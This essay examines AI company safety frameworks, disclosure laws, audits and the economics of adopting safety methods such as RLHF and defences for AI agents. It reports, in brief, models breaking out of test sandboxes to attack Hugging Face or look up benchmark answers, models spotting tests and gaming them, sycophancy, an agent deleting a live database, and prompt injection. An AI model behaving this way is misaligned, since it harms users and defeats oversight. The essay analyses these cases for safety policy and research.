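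The third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision that lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. The company gave no clear reason either, though the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. Meta and Anthropic had similar provisions. If every company measures itself against the others, one that lowers its safeguards also lowers the standard for the rest, much as in the laboratory games where groups sank to the lowest effort.

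In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) calls this the policy's most significant update. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in safety rules, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

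Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic thought it had broken its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them, especially if other developers didn't make similar ones. Both can be true, since a promise that allows revision is still a promise, but outsiders shouldn't have counted on this one to stop a release once competitors pulled ahead. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic has since issued four more versions. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause.

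In May 2026, OpenAI issued a second framework to comply with California law, saying it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no published tiers for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations.

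The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI had published tests of whether Astra would exceed its permissions, so it had studied the danger without giving the promised rating. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before deploying models widely within the company, "rather than after".

### Results that changed a release

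Companies have also acted on test results when doing so put them at some disadvantage. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each could not rule out that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon, and each released its model with extra safeguards. Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards that May. It had developed more accurate classifiers for blocking dangerous requests to meet its own standard, so the standard also led to research that the company might otherwise have put off.

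In 2026 the main concern was hacking. Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and wrote working attacks for some of them without human guidance. Anthropic didn't release it to the general public. In June the company released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension, citing national security. The government had the power to stop a release regardless of what Anthropic's framework allowed.

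The best-documented case is Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Further tests, including a successful attack on a hardened browser, convinced the company that Astra was Critical.

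OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusal were the only protection and attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop a task, and limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It did this even though the safeguards may interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

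Astra came out on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning. The test results clearly affected how OpenAI released it, but the company was also under pressure because the government had recently restricted GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI had just had a serious security incident. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards sufficient. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have kept waiting if the safeguards had kept failing.

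In all these cases, companies took fairly cheap steps, such as adding filters, limiting access or delaying for a few weeks. Most of the promises they weakened were about open-ended pauses, which could cost far more.

### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

In May 2026, AI researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore to set priorities for safety research. In their joint conclusions, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, they claim that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

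The incident that OpenAI disclosed two months later fits the claim. During a test of hacking skills, its models broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later tested the safeguards already in its products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. Some safeguards would have spoiled the test, since a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks, but stricter isolation of the test environment and monitoring of the models wouldn't have interfered with it.

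OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to make these changes. By its account, adoption was lacking before the incident, and extending known protections to one more place would have been worthwhile without any new research. It then also did more research. In a new test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its product safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

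The Singapore group considered the science of preventing AI-made child abuse images comparatively mature, with standards and adoption lagging behind. But it didn't claim that adoption is the main shortage everywhere, and it treated models that can recognise and undermine safety tests as a major problem for research.

### Whether the tests are good enough to bind anyone

Anthropic's first reason for loosening its policy is the best argument that research is the bottleneck. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that they are clearly safe, though passing these tests doesn't show that a model would help a real attacker. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

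The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives further grounds for doubt. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Even for crimes already happening, such as AI-assisted fraud, there is little systematic data on their frequency or severity. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues noted a similar gap in evidence about how well safeguards work in real use. This is partly because companies develop and release models too quickly for anyone to test the safeguards under realistic conditions.

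An ambiguous test result can still justify a cheap precaution. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm. Filters cost 2 units and prevent half the harm, so they are worth adding if the model has more than a 4% chance of being dangerous. A pause costs 40 units and prevents the other half, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 80%. If an ambiguous test leaves the chance at 20%, the company should add filters but not pause. Companies have responded to ambiguous tests in a similar way.

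Better tests matter more for the pause. If 20% of models with ambiguous results are dangerous, a rule that required a pause after every such result would cost 40 and prevent harm worth 10 on average, for a loss of 30. A perfect test would identify the dangerous models, and pausing only for those would gain 10 each, or 2 per model tested. The test would also save the cost of filters on safe models, which averages 1.6 per model tested. It is worth 1.6 per model to a company that will never pause and 3.6 to one that will. If the test costs 3, neither it nor the rule is worth having alone, but the two together are, which makes this a complementarity trap.

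In these numbers, everyone's gains and losses count equally. But a company bears most of the cost of a pause, while the public bears most of the harm from an unsafe release, and a rival may release a similar model in the meantime. A company might therefore not wait even if a perfect test showed that its model was unsafe. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of a pause if leading companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify. This is a conditional pledge like those in the coordination games, but the Future of Life Institute points out that the companies haven't defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. A better test could help define the trigger, because rivals are more likely to agree on a threshold that they can all measure.

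### What audits add

Outsiders who read a framework can't check whether a company follows it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check this, with access to confidential records, staff and the models. It describes four levels of assurance and recommends the first, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for all frontier developers. It recommends that the leading companies soon reach the second, at which auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

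The two highest levels of auditing aren't yet feasible and need research, while the lower levels need adoption. Few companies had promised much by 2025. Anthropic committed to a roughly yearly outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. None of the twelve frameworks promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. After the Astra release, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI had assigned the missing risk tiers internally, which the Midas Project couldn't do, but an auditor can't make an ambiguous biology test clear.

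### What disclosure laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Fines run up to $1 million per violation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the law as much narrower than an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

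ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The complaint about OpenAI's risk tiers did come from a watchdog and reach the public through the press. If a violation had an even chance of leading to the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost would be $500,000, which is probably much less than a large company would lose by delaying a major model. The company might worry more about damage to its reputation.

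The law also lets each company choose its own rules. A company can break the law by carrying on after it promised to pause, but not if it said only that it "may consider" a pause, so penalties for broken promises could encourage vaguer ones. As legal deadlines approached in 2026, five leading companies published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute welcomed these as progress but found that they had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

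The EU's code of practice deals with part of this problem. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. This makes it harder for them to write a framework that commits them to nothing. But nobody yet knows how to measure some dangers, and neither the code nor SB 53 can supply the missing methods.

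Disclosure may help with that too. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain that SB 53 aims to produce evidence about AI's risks to inform later policy, so that the state doesn't have to choose between acting blindly and waiting for harm. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Mandatory standards would give companies less choice over the rules they follow, but regulators would have to decide which tests are reliable enough to require.

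## Safety methods that reached products and methods that did not

Regulators can require a safety method, but developers also adopt many methods that no law requires, usually because these add little burden. This burden is called the alignment tax. An entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, says the tax includes money, developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance. The entry describes two extremes: one where there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to release an unaligned system, and one where alignment removes everything useful about a system, so a developer has to choose between an unaligned system and none at all.

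*Current work in AI alignment*, a talk Christiano (2020) gave to an effective altruism conference, distinguished two ways to deal with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to pay it, which, according to the EA Forum reference entry *Alignment tax*, includes persuading individual developers and helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the kinds of AI that are easiest to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. The first mostly calls for adoption effort, and the second mostly calls for research. If either would be enough, a funder may not need to support both.

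### When either would do

Suppose a developer adopts a method if it is willing to pay at least what the method costs. A unit of research lowers the cost by 1, and a unit of adoption effort raises the developer's willingness to pay by 1. If the cost exceeds willingness to pay by 1, either unit is enough and the other is wasted, so research and adoption effort are substitutes. If the gap is 2, adoption requires both units, so they are complements.

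Funders seldom know the size of the gap. Let z be an outsider's best estimate of willingness minus cost, and let the chance of adoption be the logistic function

F(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is an S-shaped curve. The chance is 12% when z is −2, 50% when z is 0 and 88% when z is 2. The table shows what happens when each activity raises z by 1.

| Starting z | Chance of adoption now | One activity adds | Both add | Sum of the separate gains |
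|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.059 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.150 | 0.381 | 0.299 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.231 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.381 | 0.462 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 | 0.222 | 0.299 |

From −2, both activities together add more than the sum of their separate gains, so they are complements. From 0 they add less, so they are substitutes. Only the sum of the two activities affects F, so the cross-derivative is again the curve's second derivative,

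∂²F/∂R∂A = F″(z) = F(1 − F)(1 − 2F)

which is positive when the chance of adoption is below one half and negative when it is above. With whole units the switch comes a little earlier, at z = −1, because the second unit starts from where the first one ended.

A trap is possible on the lower part of the curve, but only within a narrow range of costs. Suppose adoption is worth 100, z starts at −2, and each activity costs 17. Either activity alone gains 15, a net loss of 2, while both together gain 38, a net gain of 4. One alone would be worth funding if each cost less than 15, and even both together would not be if each cost more than 19. When z starts lower, the trap occurs at lower costs, about 3 to 5 per activity for a z of −4. However unlikely adoption is at first, one unit of each activity together gains at most about 1.86 times the sum of their separate gains.

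The funder also doesn't have to pay for both, because two units of whichever activity is cheaper raise z just as far.

### When research also changes the benefit

So far research has only made the method cheaper to use. It can also make the method work better. Let B be the benefit if the developer adopts it, so that

V = B × F(z)

If one more unit of research raises B by B′, the cross-derivative becomes

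∂²V/∂R∂A = F(1 − F) × [B′ + B(1 − 2F)]

and research and adoption are complements whenever

B′/B > 2F − 1

When the chance of adoption is one half, any improvement in the method is enough. When it is 90%, research must raise the benefit at a rate of 80% per unit, because adoption effort can do little more to raise the chance. The next table starts from z = 0 and a benefit of 100, and compares three possible effects of a unit of research.

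| Effect of the research | Research alone adds | Adoption effort alone adds | Both add | Sum of the separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the cost by 1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 38.1 | 46.2 |
| Lowers the cost by 1 and doubles the benefit | 96.2 | 23.1 | 126.2 | 119.3 |
| Raises the cost by 1 and doubles the benefit | 3.8 | 23.1 | 50.0 | 26.9 |

The last row is the most worrying. Researchers invent a method that is much stronger but also more expensive to use, and unless willingness to pay rises too, the lower chance of adoption nearly cancels the extra strength. If each activity costs 24, neither is worth funding alone, but the two together gain 50 at a cost of 48. This trap arises at even odds of adoption, and here the funder can't escape it by doubling the research, at least if a second unit has the same effects as the first. The second unit would double the benefit and raise the cost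 of use again, bringing the total to 400 × 0.119, or about 48, slightly less than the 50 the funder started with.

B includes benefits to everyone, but a developer's willingness to pay depends mainly on the part it keeps. A method that improves the product for paying customers can have a negative tax, and the developer will then want it without anyone campaigning for it.

### Training on human feedback

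This is roughly how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) spread. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula, which they saw as a step towards safe AI. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A separate model learned to predict these choices, and the robot's training rewarded behaviour that this model scored highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

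OpenAI researchers then applied the method to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model trained this way to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

The commercial breakthrough came in 2022 with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model, had been trained to continue text from the internet, so it often failed to do what users asked. The researchers retrained it using example answers written by about 40 contractors, who also ranked the model's attempts. People preferred the answers from a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.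 When both had 175 billion, people preferred the retrained version about 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the text provided, its answers contained made-up information about half as often (21% against 41%).

The alignment tax was small. The retrained models did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of the loss. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing power needed to train GPT-3. Also in 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that RLHF made small models worse at many tasks but made their larger models better at some. OpenAI made the retrained models the default for its business customers in January 2022 and used the same approach for ChatGPT that November, and other developers followed.

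More effort to get RLHF adopted would have added almost nothing, because F was already close to 1. Once everyone uses a method, only B can still be improved. The product benefit that drove RLHF's adoption is not the same as its safety benefit, and RLHF rewards whatever the people giving feedback like. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training, the resulting model flattered them.

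Some safety researchers have also objected that RLHF sped up the race to build stronger AI by making chatbots worth paying for. Christiano argued in a 2023 essay on the impact of RLHF research that its effect on the pace of AI was modest, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. This is plausible, but if companies would soon have developed something like RLHF for commercial reasons, the safety researchers who developed it first also deserve less credit for its benefits.

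### Defences that AI agents did not use

Work on securing AI agents has had a more uneven reception. An agent can run commands, edit files and browse the web for its user. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. An agent asked to summarise someone's email might then forward their passwords instead.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, compared the defences that academics study with the ones that companies use. They searched leading conferences from 2022 to April 2026, as well as preprints, and collected 59 papers. They also collected 26 security plugins and 21 widely used agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. For the agent systems, they relied on public documents such as manuals, engineering blogs and incident reports. Two researchers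 separately classified a random fifth of the papers and systems and agreed on a scheme. One of them then classified the rest, and the other checked samples.

| Defence | How it works | Papers | Systems using it (of 21) | Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user limits which files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | The agent pauses until the user allows an action | 5 | 15 | 4 |
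| Policy specification | Someone writes rules for what the agent may do | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labelling | Labels mark data or tools as trusted or untrusted, and the system tracks them | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Software checks each action against the user's original request | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the unused defences did well in their inventors' tests. TaskShield, which uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's task, let only about 2% of attacks succeed. CaMeL, a trust-labelling system, was provably secure on 77% of the tasks its developers tried.

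Wang and colleagues think companies were guided by experience rather than laziness or conservatism. In their view, product teams learned that a person's direct decision is more reliable than a model's guess about what the person wants. A request such as "fix this bug" doesn't settle whether the agent may read a password file, and an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that guards it. On this reading, researchers had spent years trying to remove users from decisions they needed to make.

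If this is right, a campaign to get companies to use intent anchoring would have been wasted, but time spent with product teams before the research began could have been very valuable, because it would have changed what the researchers built. A month of watching programmers approve an agent's commands might have led to a paper on how to ask for approval less often. A funder who counted that month as adoption effort, and judged it by how many companies adopted the existing defence, would have seen no value in it. In the model, time like this acts mainly as research does, by raising B and lowering the cost.

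The counts support this reading less firmly than Wang and colleagues suggest. They describe trust labelling and intent anchoring as the categories academics study most, but their table has more papers on policy specification than on any other defence, and 14 systems use some form of it. Intent anchoring has five papers, the same number as runtime approval. They also left out defences that involve no human, so the zeros don't show how many companies use fully automatic filters.

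The mismatch is clearer in policy specification. Academics mostly wrote precise rules in special languages, which separate software can enforce exactly. Companies mostly offered settings files or let users write instructions in plain English. Four of the companies' rule systems were plain-language or simple controls for ordinary users, while none of the 13 papers expected ordinary users to write the rules. The companies' version is easier to use but often weaker, because in several products only the model itself enforces a plain-English rule, and an attacker may have fooled that model. Users therefore wanted rules, but perhaps not the kind researchers offered.

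Another problem is that some of the papers are recent. All eight on trust labelling date from September 2024 or later, and two of the five on intent anchoring came out in 2026, within four months of the survey's cutoff. RLHF took about five years to go from training a simulated robot to being the default in commercial products, so a count of zero after a year and a half may show only that product teams haven't yet had time to adopt a method.

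### Widely used does not mean satisfactory

The survey also does not show that companies had solved the problem. A single request to reorganise code can trigger dozens of approval requests, and users soon approve them without reading. Many products let the user click "always allow", which reduces interruptions but permanently expands what the agent can do. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave the agent too much access.

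Companies have found partial remedies of their own. Anthropic reports that running Claude Code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where most actions are harmless, reduced approval requests by 84%. The sandbox makes academic alternatives somewhat less valuable, but only if someone sets it up correctly.

RTBAS, published in February 2025, looks like the most promising of the unused methods. It estimates how risky each action is and asks the user only about the risky ones. In its developers' tests, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. Fifteen of the 21 systems already ask for approval, so RTBAS would improve an existing feature rather than replace it, but none of them uses it. Perhaps nobody has paid for the engineering needed to fit it into a product, or perhaps its risk estimates fail on real customers' messy tasks and product teams know it.

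Wang and colleagues consider several explanations for the zeros. Trust labelling might require too much effort from users, but companies haven't adopted the easier versions either. Intent anchoring requires no effort from users, so effort can't explain why companies haven't adopted it. The researchers suggest that customers may not value a protection they never see, and that an agent that refuses a legitimate request for no visible reason is especially annoying. Nobody has tested these explanations. The remedy depends on which is right, since better marketing might help with an invisible protection, but unexplained refusals need more research.

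### Researchers who work beside the users

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has moved closer to the people who use its results. Its main aim used to be to explain fully how a neural network works by breaking it down into parts that people could understand. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

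Much of the reason is demand from inside the company. Staff who investigate a model's bad behaviour, such as a cyberattack on real systems or an attempt to hide a forbidden action, want to know what caused it. They used to learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before answering, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Methods that look inside the model became more valuable because reading the written reasoning, an easier substitute, was becoming less informative.

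Research and use already overlap in one of the team's tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put into words the numbers that represent its internal state, and another copy to reconstruct the numbers from that description. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked the results with other methods. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's internal state indicated that it was in a test, although its written output never mentioned this.

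According to Lindsey, Anthropic now also runs product monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, though the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Of the four stages of use, they have passed publication and reached the company's routine work. More persuasion is unlikely to extend their use much until they make fewer mistakes.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. The company's interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making AI go well, and to measure its progress by experiment.

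Working to an 18-month horizon can rule out research that becomes useful later. In 2017, a team that did only what a product could use within 18 months would probably not have taught simulated robots to do backflips. If every interpretability team shifts to short-term work, nobody may be ready when demand changes again. This is less worrying at Anthropic because its team shifted partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to reach, and it continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

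### Moonshot's cut to its model's hacking ability

The Chinese company Moonshot accepted a visible loss of hacking ability in its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. Users can remove most of its safeguards, and Moonshot can't recall it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do.

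Moonshot measured the effect on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cut undid only about a sixth of the improvement in hacking since K3, so the released model is still far better at it than K3 was. But it scored below DeepSeek's model, while the uncut version would have scored highest among the open models in the table. If attackers can already download DeepSeek's model, the comparison with that model may matter more than the comparison with K3. A rule of staying just below the strongest open rival would keep the best hacking ability among open models from rising, but would not reduce it.

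The alignment tax here is the useful ability lost along with the 9.5 points, such as skill at finding flaws in order to fix them. The 9.5 points themselves don't quite count, because losing them was the purpose. The tax was probably small for ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the released model 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Comparing the released model with the uncut version on the same test would measure the tax directly.

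Moonshot had probably also become more willing to give something up for safety. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government institutes had tested K3 and found that it helped with hacking "without pushback". In July the White House accused the company of using banned chips, and in August K3 drew criticism for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls the company's account of the cut unusually frank for a product launch, which would make sense if Moonshot was trying to reassure governments.

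An easy-to-adopt method and outside pressure therefore arrived at about the same time, and we can't tell from one release whether either would have been enough alone. If Moonshot was already close to making the cut, the two were substitutes. A deeper cut might be different, because removing enough material to bring the score back to 33% could make the model worse at ordinary programming. That case would resemble the last row of the earlier table, where a developer must be willing to give up more to use a stronger method.

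### Telling a starved complement from an unwanted product

An unused defence such as RTBAS may be valuable but lack a complement that someone could supply, or it may be a product that nobody needs. The adoption count is the same in both cases, so a funder can only tell which it is by changing something and seeing whether adoption changes.

Suppose a funder recruits 40 teams that build AI agents and randomly assigns them to four groups of ten. The first group gets the defence as published. The second also gets an engineer for two months to fit it into the product. The third gets a version the researchers redesigned after watching the product's users. The fourth gets the engineer and the redesign. Six months after the help ends, the funder counts the teams that still use the defence. The numbers below are invented to show how the results would differ.

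| Explanation | As published | With an engineer | Redesigned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption was neglected | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| The research missed what users needed | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Research and adoption were starved complements | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Nobody needs it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ten teams per group is a small sample, but it is enough to detect differences this large. If the engineer made no difference, a split as uneven as six against none would occur only about 1% of the time. The delay before counting matters because a team may use almost anything while someone else is doing the work. The factory trial in Sialkot had only part of this design, since it tested how a bonus affected use of the existing die but did not offer a faster one.

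Most funders can't run such a trial, but they can often learn from past cases. Demand sometimes rises for outside reasons. When the EU's marking rules took effect, for example, Anthropic built a text watermark on Google's published method. If companies adopt a method quickly at such a moment, it had gone unused for lack of demand. If companies suffer the exact attack that a defence prevents and can afford to respond, but build something else, the defence was probably the wrong product. What they build instead is useful evidence about what researchers should work on.

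Interviews can narrow things down further if the questions are specific. If a product manager says that a defence would need to respond within a tenth of a second, rather than just that it is interesting, the researchers have a target, and the funder can check whether the product team adopts the defence once it meets that target. If the manager then keeps raising new objections, the first one probably wasn't the real reason for not adopting it.

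These tests measure what developers want, which isn't always what the public needs. A defence that protects strangers from a customer's agent may be very valuable and still fail in all four groups, because neither the developer nor the customer benefits from it. Before dismissing such a defence as unwanted, the funder should add a group of teams that are required or paid to use it, and measure how much harm it prevents. If preventing that harm is worth more than the defence costs, adoption requires a law or a subsidy, and a redesign or an engineer's help would not be enough.
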